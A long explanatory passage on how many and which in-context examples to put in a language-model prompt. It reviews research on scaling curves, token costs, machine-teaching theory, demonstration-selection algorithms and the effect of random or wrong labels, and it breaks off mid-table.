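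OpenAI's models scored the responses to 1,000 requests from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety. The base version of Llama 2 70B averaged 3.33 with a plain template, 4.62 with the rules and one example, and 4.74 with the rules and three examples. Meta's tuned version averaged 4.67. Going from three to eight examples made Llama 2 7B much safer but lowered its other scores, and left Mistral 7B's average almost unchanged.

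Lin and colleagues argue that tuning mostly changes style. They took answers from a tuned Llama 2 and checked which token the base version would have chosen at each point. The two agreed on 78% of tokens, and most of the large differences were in words like "However" and "Thank". If the base model already has the knowledge, the examples only have to show the style. *Take Off the Training Wheels* (2025) adds that examples aren't always needed throughout a response, which fits Lin and colleagues' finding that the two versions differ most near the beginning.

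*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested the claim on more models with MT-Bench, a benchmark in which each question has a follow-up. The tuned versions had higher average scores for all nine base models. On the opening question alone, URIAL scored higher for two of them, both from Lin and colleagues' original study. One of the two is the first Mistral 7B. *RIDE* (2025) also reports that restyled examples beat the tuned version of this model, but that doesn't show that examples beat tuning for other models.

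URIAL's examples don't account for all of its success. Zhao and colleagues tested a newer Mistral base model, always choosing the most probable next token as Lin and colleagues had done. The model scored 6.6 out of 10 on the opening questions with no examples and 7.0 with URIAL.

Adding examples from a high-quality dataset raised the scores for opening questions until there were about 20 or 30 examples. The scores for follow-up questions fell as examples were added, eventually below those of the base model with no examples. Every example had a single question and answer, and the models seem to have picked up that pattern too. Adding a second question to each of URIAL's examples, while still using only three examples, raised Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score from 5.3 to 6.4.

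Choosing examples carefully could also work as well as adding more of them. Zhao and colleagues tried 100 candidates as a fourth example and kept the one that gave the highest score. For both models they tested, adding it matched the best result from adding random examples. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 6.95 to 7.61, and a fifth and sixth example chosen the same way added only 0.20 more.

### Why the curves flatten or fall

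The Bayesian formula predicts that curves flatten as typical examples have fewer rival interpretations left to rule out. The well-chosen fourth example fits this account, since it probably conveyed information that dozens of random examples mostly repeated.

Real models also seem to use additional examples less efficiently than an ideal learner. Joo and Klabjan (2025), in *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, trained small transformers to predict points on wavy curves from noisy examples. The number of waves in each curve varied, so the transformers had to infer how complicated the curve was. Joo and Klabjan compared the transformers with a Bayesian predictor that uses the examples optimally. For easy accuracy targets, which took about 19 examples on average, the transformers needed at most 10% more examples than the Bayesian predictor. For the hardest targets, they needed about 45% more.

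Joo and Klabjan trace this to a part of the error that more examples don't remove. Suppose an ideal learner's error after $t$ examples is $C/\sqrt{t}$, and the transformer's error is always higher by a fixed amount $\varepsilon$. To get the error down to $q$, they need

$$t_{\text{ideal}} = \frac{C^2}{q^2}, \qquad t_{\text{model}} = \frac{C^2}{(q-\varepsilon)^2}$$

With $C=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.02$, the ideal learner needs 25 examples to reach an error of 0.2, and the transformer needs 31. For an error of 0.1 they need 100 and 156, and for 0.04 they need 625 and 2,500. The transformer's error stays above 0.02 however many examples it gets. In Joo and Klabjan's experiments, larger networks and longer training prompts reduced the excess error but didn't eliminate it. The experiments used small networks on an artificial task, so the percentages don't carry over to commercial models.

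Neither explanation accounts for accuracy that falls as examples are added. An ideal learner would ignore a redundant example, and the error of Joo and Klabjan's transformers kept decreasing. But results on Banking77 show that extra examples can reduce accuracy. The model scored 90% with the 77 most similar examples and 53% with the 5,390 most similar, even though the longer prompt included the same 77.

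A likely cause is that models handle long prompts imperfectly. *AdapShot* cites Zou and colleagues (2025), who distinguish tasks where the model only needs the examples that resemble the query from tasks where it has to learn from all of them. Models handled 64,000 tokens on the first kind of task, but some did worse at 16,000 on the second. Working out a rule by elimination requires comparing many examples, so it probably belongs to the second kind. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) also found that gains in translating into languages with little training data levelled off after roughly 16,000 to 65,000 tokens of examples, although the context window held a million.

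### When to stop, and what the examples cost

Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025), in *The Few-shot Dilemma*, gradually increased the number of examples to find the best count for each model when classifying software requirements, since too many made some models worse. A prompt writer can do the same with a development set, a collection of labelled inputs kept out of the prompt:

1. Decide how many extra tokens per query a one-point gain in accuracy is worth.
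2. Test the prompt with no examples, then with the smallest set that rules out the listed rivals and covers every class.
3. Double the number of examples until two doublings in a row bring no clear gain.
4. Test the largest affordable set once, even if the curve looks flat.
5. Keep the smallest set for which no larger one offers a gain that is both clearer than chance and worth its tokens.

One disappointing result isn't a reason to stop adding examples, because Phi-4-mini needed more than five to recover. The fourth step is for cases like Qwen3-14B on geometry, where doubling the number of examples didn't help the first two times but added 8 points the third time.

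The Banking77 accuracies are for Llama 3.1 8B with randomly chosen examples. The 5,390 examples filled 128,000 tokens, or about 24 tokens each.

| Examples | Accuracy | Tokens of examples per query | Extra tokens per point gained since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.0% | 0 | – |
| 77 | 68.0% | 1,800 | 73 |
| 385 | 78.2% | 9,100 | 720 |
| 3,850 | 80.8% | 91,400 | 32,000 |
| 5,390 | 82.3% | 128,000 | 24,000 |

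If a percentage point of accuracy is worth up to 1,000 tokens per query, the writer should stop at 385 examples. Sorting 10,000 messages then takes about 91 million tokens of examples, compared with 1.28 billion if the examples fill the context window. Using the 77 examples most similar to each message takes 18 million tokens and gives 90% accuracy, but someone has to build a system to find them.

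The amount of computation depends on whether the examples change between queries, as well as on the number of tokens. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching*, point out that a system can process a fixed set of examples once and reuse the result for every query. If the set changes with each query, the system has to process it again each time. The extra computation hardly matters for 77 short examples but becomes substantial with thousands.

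Worked solutions use many more tokens than short labelled examples. Chung and colleagues' geometry solutions can be around 700 tokens long, about 30 times the length of a Banking77 example, so 128 of them take roughly 90,000 tokens per problem. For software agents, an example may be the complete record of an earlier job. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (Gupta, Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that one record of a similar job raised success on everyday tasks in simulated apps by 29 points, but each further record added about 100,000 tokens to a job. Short excerpts shown only at the relevant step also helped and added very few tokens.

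The size of the development set limits how small a change in accuracy the writer can detect. With 400 messages and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400), or 2 points, so a gain of one point could easily be chance. In the earlier case where one message in fifty is calm and names a deadline, a model that follows the rival rule "deadline and anger" also loses only 2 points of accuracy, so the curve can look flat while the model still follows that rule.

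## Choosing the set as a machine-teaching problem

A writer with room for only a few examples has good reason to choose them carefully, because one calm message with a deadline can eliminate a rival rule that a hundred random messages might leave in place. Machine teaching treats this choice as an optimisation problem. The teacher already has the rule and wants data that will lead a particular learner to it, whereas in machine learning someone has data and wants a rule.

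### An error plus a cost

Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, describe two nested problems. The learner has to turn a set of examples into a rule, and the teacher has to pick the set so that this rule has a small error and the set doesn't cost too much. For a prompt, the learner is the frozen language model reading the demonstrations. Write $f$ for the target rule, $M(D,x)$ for the model's answer to query $x$ after reading the demonstrations $D$, $c(D)$ for what they cost, and $\lambda$ for the price of a unit of cost. The teacher's problem is then

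$$\min_{D}\;\Pr_x\big[M(D,x)\neq f(x)\big]+\lambda\,c(D)$$

If 1,000 tokens per query are worth one percentage point of accuracy, the error and token penalty for Llama 3.1 8B on Banking77 add up to 32.0 + 1.8 = 33.8 with 77 random examples, 21.8 + 9.1 = 30.9 with 385, and 19.2 + 91.4 = 110.6 with 3,850. The total is lowest at 385 examples, where the stopping rule also ended up. The formula also applies to different sets of the same size, and comparing those is the hard part.

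Zhu and colleagues also give two variants. The teacher can set a maximum error and look for the set with the lowest cost, or set a maximum cost and look for the set with the smallest error. If no error is allowed and the cost is the number of examples, the first variant reduces to finding the smallest teaching set.

Someone who already knows a rule may still need examples to teach it. Zhu and colleagues point out that people can know how to judge every case and still be unable to write the rule down. The firm's staff are in this position with the phrase "as soon as you can".

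The best set of examples depends on the learner. Suppose the target is a line through zero with a slope of 2. The single example x = 1, y = 2 teaches this to a learner that picks the slope $w$ with the smallest squared error. A learner that minimises $(y-wx)^2+0.25w^2$ also penalises large slopes, so it gets 1.6 from the same example. To teach it a slope of 2 with one example at x = 1, the teacher has to show y = 2.5, which isn't on the line. Nobody has a formula for how a language model gets from examples to a rule, so the teacher can't calculate the best set this way and can only try a set and look at the model's answers.

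Zhu and colleagues also distinguish between teachers who pick examples from a fixed pool and teachers who can make up their own. Most selection algorithms for prompts pick from a pool, but the firm could probably write a calm message with a deadline faster than it could find one in its inbox.

### The Bayesian teacher

If the learner updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the teacher can work out how much each set would help. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, describe a teacher who is more likely to pick a set $D$ the more strongly it would make the learner believe in the target $h$. Write $L(h\mid D)$ for that belief and $T(D)$ for the probability that the teacher picks $D$:

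$$T(D)\propto L(h\mid D)^{\alpha}$$

The probabilities of all the possible sets add up to one. The exponent α measures how selective the teacher is. At α = 0, the teacher picks a set uniformly at random, and at α = 1, it picks sets with probability proportional to the learner's belief. When α is large, the teacher almost always picks the best set.

Their example is teaching someone the concept of even numbers. The sets {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} both fit, and random draws with replacement are equally likely to produce either. But someone who sees {2, 2, 2} will probably conclude that the concept is just the number 2. Suppose the learner considers only "even numbers up to 1,000" and "the number 2", finds them equally plausible, and assumes the examples were drawn at random. Under the first rule, each draw had a 1 in 500 chance of being a 2, so {2, 2, 2} makes the odds against that rule 125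 million to one. {2, 18, 202} rules out "the number 2" completely.

The set {2, 18, 202} also has a flaw, because all three numbers end in 2 or 8. Only 200 numbers up to 1,000 do, so a learner who also considered that rule would favour it over "even" by about 16 to 1, unless its prior favoured "even". Replacing 202 with 204 rules out the "ends in 2 or 8" rule, but a Bayesian teacher will make this change only if that rule is among the hypotheses it considers.

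The same calculation works for the message task. Suppose two rules remain, the deadline rule with a prior of 0.2 and the angry-tone rule with a prior of 0.8, and the error rate is 5%. Four of the eight kinds of message distinguish the rules. An example of one of these four raises the learner's belief in the deadline rule to 0.83, while an example of any other kind leaves it at 0.2. A teacher with α = 0 picks a useful message half the time, compared with 81% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 3.

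People seem to teach in roughly this way. Ho and colleagues had 59 people move across a grid towards one of three possible goals. Some only had to reach the goal, while others also had to show a partner where it was. Those showing a partner took a route that pointed to one goal and not another on an average of 1.82 trials out of 3, compared with 1.05 for the rest. In another experiment, some coloured tiles cost points, and a standard algorithm inferred which ones from people's routes. Its inferences were better when people were showing the task, even though it assumed they were just doing it. A learner can therefore benefit from well-chosen examples without knowing that anyone chose them.

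### Transformers as the learners

This helps a prompt writer only if a transformer can use a well-chosen set. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*, tested this on small transformers they trained from scratch. Each training prompt listed inputs with yes-or-no features, labelled by a rule that was new for each prompt. The network had to predict every label from the examples before it. When the rule was a conjunction over 28 features and the examples were random, the networks were always right by the end of a 70-example prompt.

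The researchers then began each prompt with the smallest teaching set for its rule, which is k + 2 examples for a conjunction with *k* conditions, and continued with random examples. Immediately after the teaching set, the networks answered all or nearly all examples correctly. The same was true for disjunctions and for two richer families of rules that combine three conjunctions or three disjunctions. On those families, networks that got only random examples reached about 95% accuracy after 100 examples.

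What the networks had seen in training made all the difference:

| Training prompts for conjunctions | Tested on prompts that open with a teaching set | Tested on random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Random examples only | Needs more examples than the teaching set | Does well |
| Teaching set first | Perfect after k + 2 examples | Does poorly |
| Half of each kind | Nearly optimal | Nearly optimal |

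The network in the first row was given enough information to identify the rule but couldn't use it. The network in the last row adapted to whichever kind of prompt it got.

The perfect scores may overstate how much the networks reasoned by elimination. The researchers built every teaching set by the same recipe, so a network could learn to read the set as a code. This is clearest in sparse parity, where the label depends on whether an odd number of certain features are present. With two relevant features out of ten, the networks did barely better than guessing after 140 random examples, but were right after a teaching set of two. Each example in that set has only one feature present, a relevant one, so the set practically lists the relevant features. Goldman and Kearns had defined teaching in a way that excludes such private codes.

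Pretrained language models were trained on both chosen textbook examples and lists not designed to teach anything. They might therefore resemble the network with mixed training, but the experiment can't show this. Bhattamishra and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B on random examples only. With up to seven features, all three did at least as well as copying the label of the most similar example. With 15, GPT-4 did slightly better than this baseline. They left open whether the models can learn faster from more informative examples. The experiment by Tong and colleagues with countries and sports comes close to testing this, since identifying pairs helped a large Qwen model far more than ambiguous ones.

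### Where language models depart from the theory

In the classical theory, the teacher knows which rules the learner considers. With a language model, the writer has to guess. If the model considers fewer rules than the writer thinks, some of the examples are unnecessary. If it considers more, the examples may also fit an unintended rule that the writer overlooked.

The theory also assumes that the learner drops any rule that contradicts an example. Language models violate this assumption badly. For example, text-davinci-002 kept following rival features even when half of its examples contradicted them. *Finding Support Examples for In-Context Learning* (Li and Qiu, 2023) reports another case, in which a model classified film reviews by sentiment. Accuracy was 82.0% with one particular positive review as the only demonstration and 85.3% with one particular negative review, but it fell to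 56.0%, close to guessing, with both in the prompt. Under the theory, adding a second correct example can rule out more wrong rules but cannot restore any already ruled out.

Finally, the order of the examples affects what a language model does, sometimes a great deal, but the theory treats them as an unordered set. The teacher therefore has to choose a sequence, which multiplies the number of options.

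### Why nobody can try every set

A writer who can't predict the effect of a set can't test every set either, because there are too many. There are about 5.5 × 10¹³ ways to pick 8 examples from a pool of 200. Testing a thousand sets per second would take more than 1,700 years, and each test requires running the model on a whole development set. Counting the 40,320 possible orders of each set brings the total to about 2 × 10¹⁸. Even a pool of 50 allows 537 million sets of 8.

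In the message task, repeatedly adding the example that removed the most rivals was a good shortcut because each example removed the same rivals whatever else was in the prompt. The two film reviews show that, with a language model, which rivals an example removes can depend on the rest of the prompt.

Testing a random sample of sets is feasible, but luck strongly affects which set scores highest. Li and Qiu tried 640 random sets on 100 labelled inputs each and kept the best. On new inputs, the winning sets averaged 50.1% accuracy over eight classification tasks, compared with 44.2% for random sets. The gain is so small because, even if all 640 sets had a true accuracy of 50%, the best would score about 65% on 100 inputs by chance. More sensible searches therefore start by using the model to find promising examples.

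### Scoring examples with the model's own probabilities

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Latent Variable Models*, start from the Bayesian reading of in-context learning. They look for the examples that make the model most confident about which task it is doing, which is what a very selective Bayesian teacher would do. Since nobody can inspect the model's belief in a task directly, they construct something to stand for it:

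1. Add ten new tokens to the vocabulary of a small model, GPT-2 Large. Train only the numbers that represent these tokens, so that placing the tokens next to an input leads the model to the correct answer. The tokens now work like an instruction in a language only the model can read.
2. Put each candidate example in front of the model and measure how probable it finds the ten tokens as a continuation, compared with the tokens for other tasks.
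3. Use the four examples with the highest scores as demonstrations, in the small model or in a larger one.

Writing θ for the task, the method treats the examples as independent pieces of evidence:

$$P(\theta\mid D)=\frac{\prod_{i=1}^{k}P(\theta\mid x_i,y_i)}{P(\theta)^{k-1}}$$

This reduces the search to scoring each candidate once, because the best set is the *k* examples with the highest individual scores. But two nearly identical messages both get full credit, even though the second rules out nothing new. Wang, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that good examples may not work well together and leave the search for good combinations to later work.

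The method improved accuracy over random choice by a relative 12.5% across eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models and eight classification tasks. The improvement disappeared when the researchers replaced the learned tokens with random ones. For film reviews, the method tended to pick long, complicated examples, some containing a "but". It also helped with school mathematics, but the test used only 200 problems, so the gains of about four points could be partly due to chance.

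Li and Qiu's method does take account of how examples combine. They call the examples it finds "support examples", after the few data points that determine the boundary in an older kind of classifier. The method begins by scoring how much a candidate $(x,y)$ helps the model with other labelled inputs $(x',y')$:

$$I(x,y)=\sum_{(x',y')}\big[p(y'\mid x,y,x')-p(y'\mid x')\big]$$

Each term is the rise in the probability of a correct answer when the candidate is the only demonstration. The search then has these steps:

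1. Score all candidates on a small sample of inputs and discard the worst half or two thirds. Repeat with a larger sample until 500 candidates remain, so that most of the computation goes to promising ones.
2. Put together eight starting sets from examples with high scores and different effects. Two examples count as similar if they help with the same inputs, whatever their wording.
3. Make new versions of each set by swapping in an example that scores well but doesn't duplicate the others, or by shuffling the order.
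4. Test the new versions on 100 labelled inputs, keep the best eight, and repeat for ten rounds.

The search contributes more than the filter. When GPT-2 Large had to tell subjective from objective sentences, its accuracy was 55.0% with random examples, 65.8% with examples that had passed the filter, and 86.4% when the search was added. The chosen sets also beat random ones on three other models, by 7 to 15 points on average. Zhu and colleagues note that one set generally can't teach several different learners perfectly, so this result is encouraging for anyone who expects to change models. However, two of the three were other versions of GPT-2, and the third was a similar model with 2.7 billion parameters.

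### Shrinking the pool and predicting success

*Large Language Models are Demonstration Pre-Selectors for Themselves* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) only removes redundant examples from the pool and leaves the final choice to another method. The paper calls one example sufficient for another if the model answers the second correctly after reading the first. An example is necessary if removing it from the prompt turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

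The FEEDER algorithm takes the examples in pairs and runs the model on each one with the other as the demonstration. If only one example is sufficient for the model to answer the other correctly, FEEDER keeps that one. If both are, it keeps one of them, and if neither is, it keeps both. The remaining examples can go through further rounds as groups, but one round was enough in practice.

Suppose a model reads the furious demand for 40 euros by Friday, follows the angry-tone rule, and so gets the polite request for a key wrong. If it reads the polite request instead and gets the furious demand right, FEEDER discards the furious message and keeps the polite one, which is more informative. So the test can favour examples that distinguish between rules, even if nobody has listed the rules. FEEDER is also likely to discard a message that the model always gets right.

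Jin and colleagues report that half of the pool could be enough to match or beat the full pool's results. The effect was large for some small models. Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters went from 67.2% to 77.6% at judging whether sentences are grammatical, using five examples similar to the query. For Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters, the gains on mathematics and science questions were mostly about one or two points, and the results varied by several points between runs.

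Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Easier to Judge than to Find*, avoid searching for the best set. Their system, DiSP, draws random sets and uses a cheap predictor to judge whether each one will work for the query at hand:

1. Run the language model on each training query with many random sets, each containing one example per class, and record how often it succeeds.
2. Sort the queries into four levels of difficulty by success rate, and train a small classifier to predict the level from the query alone.
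3. For each level except the hardest, train a judge that predicts from a query and a set whether the model will answer correctly.
4. For a new query, draw random sets until the judge accepts one or the budget runs out. If it runs out, or the query is at the hardest level, use a random set and flag the answer as risky.

If a fraction ρ of random sets work for a query, the probability that *K* draws include at least one that works is $1-(1-\rho)^K$. With ρ = 0.2, ten draws are enough 89% of the time, provided the judge recognises a set that works.

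DiSP may give every query different demonstrations, which makes sense if the goal is to get as many answers right as possible. This is less suitable for specifying one rule. If two similar messages come with different demonstrations, the model may treat them differently, and the firm has no single prompt to inspect.

### Contrasting pairs

People who write examples by hand often use pairs that look alike but belong in different classes. *Optimizing In-Context Demonstrations for LLM-based Automated Grading* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates this for marking students' and teachers' written answers. Its method, GUIDE, looks for answers with very similar meanings but different grades, because most marking errors are between neighbouring grades. It adds these answers to the current set or swaps them in, and favours sets that are short, full of contrasts and lead to accurate marking. This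 is close to the machine-teaching formula of error plus cost, with a bonus for contrast.

Testing every candidate set would be too expensive, so a statistical model predicts which one is worth testing next. GUIDE tests 32 sets in each of five rounds. Between rounds, GPT-4o-mini writes new explanations of why each answer deserves its grade rather than the one above or below. Optimising the prompt for one exam question costs $5 to $8.

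On chemistry answers, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 80% with GUIDE, 76% with a similar method that doesn't look for contrasts, and 69% with a fixed set of examples. On teachers' answers about how to teach mathematics, the figures were 71%, 66% and 59%. It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the pairs, because the new explanations also changed the prompt. The test sets were also small, with fewer than 50 answers per task.

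In the message task, a close pair can rule out most of the candidate rules without isolating the target. The furious demand for money by Friday goes in A, and the same message without its deadline goes in B. Four of the twelve rules listed earlier fit this pair: the deadline rule and the three that are too narrow, such as "deadline and anger". A calm message with and without a deadline also fits four, the deadline rule and three that are too broad. Only the deadline rule fits both pairs.

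Goldman and Kearns's recipe for conjunctions avoids this problem, because it combines close pairs with two A messages that differ in every irrelevant feature.

### Language models as teachers

A writer can also ask a language model to choose the examples. In *Toward In-Context Teaching*, Ross and Andreas (2024) tested how well GPT-4 teaches students who start with a misconception. In one task, a function might return an answer only for numbers greater than 2, while the student believes the limit is 4. Only the inputs 3 and 4 reveal the mistake, so a good teacher shows one of them early. The other tasks were adding and multiplying fractions and forming the past tense of English verbs.

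With simulated students who updated their beliefs by Bayes' rule, GPT-4's choice of examples worked better than random selection but worse than that of ATOM, a program designed for the task. ATOM infers the student's probable misconception from their answers, then picks the example that most increases the student's belief in the correct rule. With human students, GPT-4 and ATOM did about equally well, and both beat random selection. GPT-4 tended to begin with small numbers, which may be easier for people.

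GPT-4 also sometimes repeated examples or stopped early, as if it had used them all. It gave some wrong outputs too, which Ross and Andreas replaced with correct ones, so a writer who takes examples from a model should check the output in each one.

None of these experiments used a language model as the student, but ATOM's procedure carries over to prompts fairly naturally. The writer gives the model a few messages to sort, looks for a wrong rule that would explain its mistakes, and adds an example that contradicts that rule. This way, the writer doesn't have to guess the model's priors in advance.

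### How much better than random choice?

The gains from choosing examples vary a lot between methods and models. The table compares accuracy with random examples and with chosen ones. For FEEDER, both columns use ten random examples, drawn from the full pool in the first column and from the reduced pool in the second.

| Method | Model and task | Random | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support examples | GPT-2 Large, eight classification tasks | 44.2% | 69.8% |
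| Learned task tokens | Llama 2 70B, school mathematics | 50.2% | 54.3% |
| Learned task tokens | GPT-3.5 Turbo, school mathematics | 76.5% | 81.2% |
| FEEDER | Llama 3 8B, school mathematics | 82.3% | 84.6% |
| FEEDER | Qwen 2.5 32B, school mathematics | 86.2% | 87.6% |
| DiSP | Llama 3 8B, five classification tasks | 73.3% | 77.6% |
| DiSP | Qwen 2.5 7B, five classification tasks | 77.8% | 82.9% |
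| GUIDE | GPT-4o-mini, marking physics answers | 75% | 92% |

The weakest model, GPT-2 Large, gained by far the most. It scored 45.6% with no examples and slightly less with random ones, which left plenty of room for improvement. Most of the other gains are between one and five points. GUIDE is the exception, perhaps because of its explanations. None of these experiments used a reasoning model.

Researchers also have an incentive to find that their own method works, so it helps to see how existing methods do in someone else's comparison. Wang, Yang and colleagues tested several rivals of DiSP on the same five tasks, with one example per class. These included BM25, which retrieves examples that share words with the query, and Uprise, Se² and SeDPO, which learn from data which examples to use.

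| How the examples were chosen | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 66.4% | 69.8% |
| Random | 73.3% | 77.8% |
| BM25 | 74.8% | 80.5% |
| Uprise | 73.6% | 80.3% |
| Se² | 72.1% | 80.1% |
| SeDPO | 71.5% | 78.4% |
| DiSP | 77.6% | 82.9% |

On Llama, two of the three learned selectors did worse than random choice and the third was only 0.3 points better. Word matching, which needs no training, beat all three on both models. Judging by the individual scores, the test sets seem to have had only about 150 queries per task, so differences of a point or two between these averages may be chance. Even so, a method that takes two and a half hours to train, as SeDPO did, should beat random choice by more than this.

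Li and Qiu found much the same with 13 older methods, which pick representative data for ordinary training. When used to choose examples for the prompt, seven of them did worse than random selection, and the best did about 5 points better.

One reason for such small differences is that the choice of examples doesn't change the result for most queries. Wang, Yang and colleagues tried 1,000 random sets on each test query. When Llama 3 8B sorted film reviews into positive and negative, it labelled 94% of the reviews correctly with nearly every set and 5% correctly with almost none. The choice of set made much difference for the remaining reviews, which were under 1% of the total. When the model sorted questions by type, that share was 28%.

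Averaged over the five tasks, about 13% of the queries depended strongly on the set, and the model already answered nearly two fifths of those correctly with random sets. Choosing a perfect set for each of these queries would therefore add about 8 points, and DiSP gained roughly half of that. A single fixed set would probably gain less, because a set that works for one query may fail for another.

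Anyone testing a selection method should compare it with several random sets that cover every class, not just with an empty prompt. A method that maximises accuracy is also unlikely to include a rare kind of message, such as a calm one with a deadline, even if only that kind rules out a particular rival rule. A writer who has listed the rival rules can add that message by hand and fill the remaining places with an algorithm or at random.

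## Whether the labels must be correct

Examples taken from a firm's old records include any labeling mistakes in those records. If one label in twenty is wrong, a prompt with 16 random examples has a 56% chance of containing at least one wrong label. In the theory of teaching sets, a single wrong label eliminates the target rule, because that rule no longer fits every example. A wrong label does less harm with a language model, but how much less depends on whether the model can already do the task.

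### Random labels on familiar tasks

In 2022, Min and colleagues reported that labels hardly needed to be correct. They gave models 16 demonstrations from each of 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, then replaced every label with one chosen at random from the possible labels. In a task with two classes, about half of these labels are correct by chance, so on average the pairing of inputs and labels carries no information. The six models ranged from versions of GPT-2 with 774 million weights to GPT-3. They tested each model with the "direct" method, which picks the most probable label after the input, and the "channel" method, which picks the label that makes the input most probable.

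Random labels usually lowered scores by no more than 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. When every label was wrong, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, kept 97% of the gain from demonstrations on multiple-choice questions. On classification it lost nearly 10 points but still did better than with no demonstrations.

Other changes to the demonstrations cost more:

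| What Min and colleagues changed | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Correct labels became random ones from the right set | 0 to 5 points lower |
| Inputs became unrelated sentences from news sites | 3 to 16 points lower in three of four set-ups |
| Labels became random English words | 5 to 16 points lower with the direct method, 0 to 2 with the channel method |
| Only the inputs or only the labels remained | About as bad as no demonstrations, or worse |

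The models seemed to need the set of possible labels, typical inputs and a format that alternates inputs and labels. In an extreme case, a version of GPT-2 that researchers had trained on many few-shot prompts kept 95% of its improvement on classification when its demonstrations paired random news sentences with random labels from the right set. Scores barely rose after eight examples, whether the labels were correct or random.

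Some results differ greatly from the averages. GPT-J lost nearly 14 points when judging the sentiment of financial news, and there were also clear losses on several hate speech datasets. Min and colleagues expected random labels to work only if a model had learned the mapping in training, and they thought it risky to rely on demonstrations for any other mapping.

### Why later experiments disagreed

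Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022) re-examined this evidence in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* and found that correct labels mattered in some experimental settings. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) ran a more demanding test in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*. They measured the performance of Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on nine tasks, using every number of examples from zero to the most that fit in the context window, which was 140 for film reviews with Llama 2.

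The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy random labels cost at the largest number of examples.

| Model | Film reviews | Subjective or objective | Financial news | Hate speech | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 28 | 40 | 30 | 16 | 13 |
| Llama 2 70B | 35 | 30 | 27 | 29 | 24 |
| Falcon 7B | 7 | 14 | 24 | 8 | 13 |
| Falcon 40B | 20 | 22 | 10 | 11 | 49 |

These losses are many times larger than the earlier average of 2.6 points. Kossen and colleagues suggest several reasons. Random labels do more harm as the number of examples grows, and the earlier study used 16. Random labels also hurt larger models more, and GPT-3 was the only model in that study with more than 20 billion parameters. Some models in the study may also have been close to chance on some tasks, so they had little accuracy to lose.

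The earlier study also measured only whether the answer was right, while Kossen and colleagues looked at its probability too. With random labels on film reviews, the probability that Llama 2 70B gave to the correct answer fell to a geometric average of about 60% of its former value. When a model could do a task with correct labels, random labels almost always made its probabilities worse.

A further experiment gradually raised the share of random labels, using film reviews and Llama 2 70B. The probabilities worsened at the lowest level tested, 20%, but accuracy stayed roughly constant until 60% of the labels were random. This is less remarkable than it sounds because, with two classes, about half of the random labels are correct, so a prompt with 60% random labels has only about 30% wrong ones.

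A firm that only needs the most probable class can tolerate a fair number of wrong labels in the demonstrations if the model is familiar with the task. A firm that sends uncertain cases to staff needs more accurate labels because it relies on the model's confidence, which wrong labels change well before they change the model's answers.

### Recognising a task without its labels

A model can recognize the task from film reviews labeled "positive" or "negative" even if every label is wrong, because it already associates praise with the word "positive". Pan and colleagues call this task recognition.

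Experiments with GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models separated task recognition from task learning. Recognition alone gave useful accuracy, but it did not improve with larger models or more demonstrations. Task learning appeared as models grew, and it improved with more demonstrations. This helps reconcile the conflicting results, because small models with few examples get most of their accuracy from recognition, which doesn't need correct labels. Larger models with many examples also learn from how inputs are paired with labels, so wrong labels reduce their accuracy more.

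The Bayesian formula shows how strong a model's expectations must be for random labels to do no harm. Suppose a learner considers two rules for film reviews, the usual one and its reverse, and favours the usual one by 99 to 1. With the 5% error rate from earlier, each correct label multiplies these odds by 19 and each wrong one divides them by 19. If 16 labels are random, the wrong ones outnumber the correct ones 40% of the time, and the learner then prefers the reversed rule. A learner that favours the usual rule by a billion to one ends up preferring the reversed rule only about 4% of the time.

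The learner may instead treat the labels as noise. It then has no reason to reverse its answers, but it should become less certain of them, and Kossen and colleagues found that random labels did make models less certain. Either way, accuracy should fall only slightly when the model gives one rule far more weight than any other. The firm's deadline rule has no such advantage over the angry-tone rule.

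Kossen and colleagues tested whether models can learn a mapping they couldn't already know, using 109 private messages between two of the authors. The model had to identify who wrote each message. The messages were unpublished, so no model could have seen them in training. All but one of the models did better than guessing, and larger Llama 2 models did better than smaller ones. Swapping the two names in every example barely changed accuracy, as expected when a model has no prior association between either name and a writing style.

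Recognition and learning may even be worth developing separately. Wang, Tang and colleagues found that the two abilities compete during training. They then combined two small models in a way that adapts to the task, and the pair outperformed a single model with more than twice as many weights.

### Wrong labels on examples that resemble the query

Many systems choose examples that are close in meaning to each query. Margatina, Schick and colleagues (2023) report in *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* that random labels do more harm when examples are chosen this way. They had found that similar examples worked better than random or deliberately varied ones, but this benefit mostly disappeared without correct labels. Performance dropped significantly on almost every dataset in this part of the study, with one entailment dataset as an exception.

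In *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024) explain this by whether the model recognises the task and whether any example in the prompt resembles the query. They tested eight models with up to 40 billion parameters. To measure recognition, they translated the model's internal state at each label into the words it most resembled. After "France: Paris" and "Germany: Berlin", "capital" ranked first at one layer. It ranked far from the top when meaningless words replaced the city names.

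For the most extreme kind of similarity, they put the query itself among the examples, with a wrong label. The results depended on whether the model recognised the task:

| | An example resembles the query | No example resembles the query |
|---|---|---|
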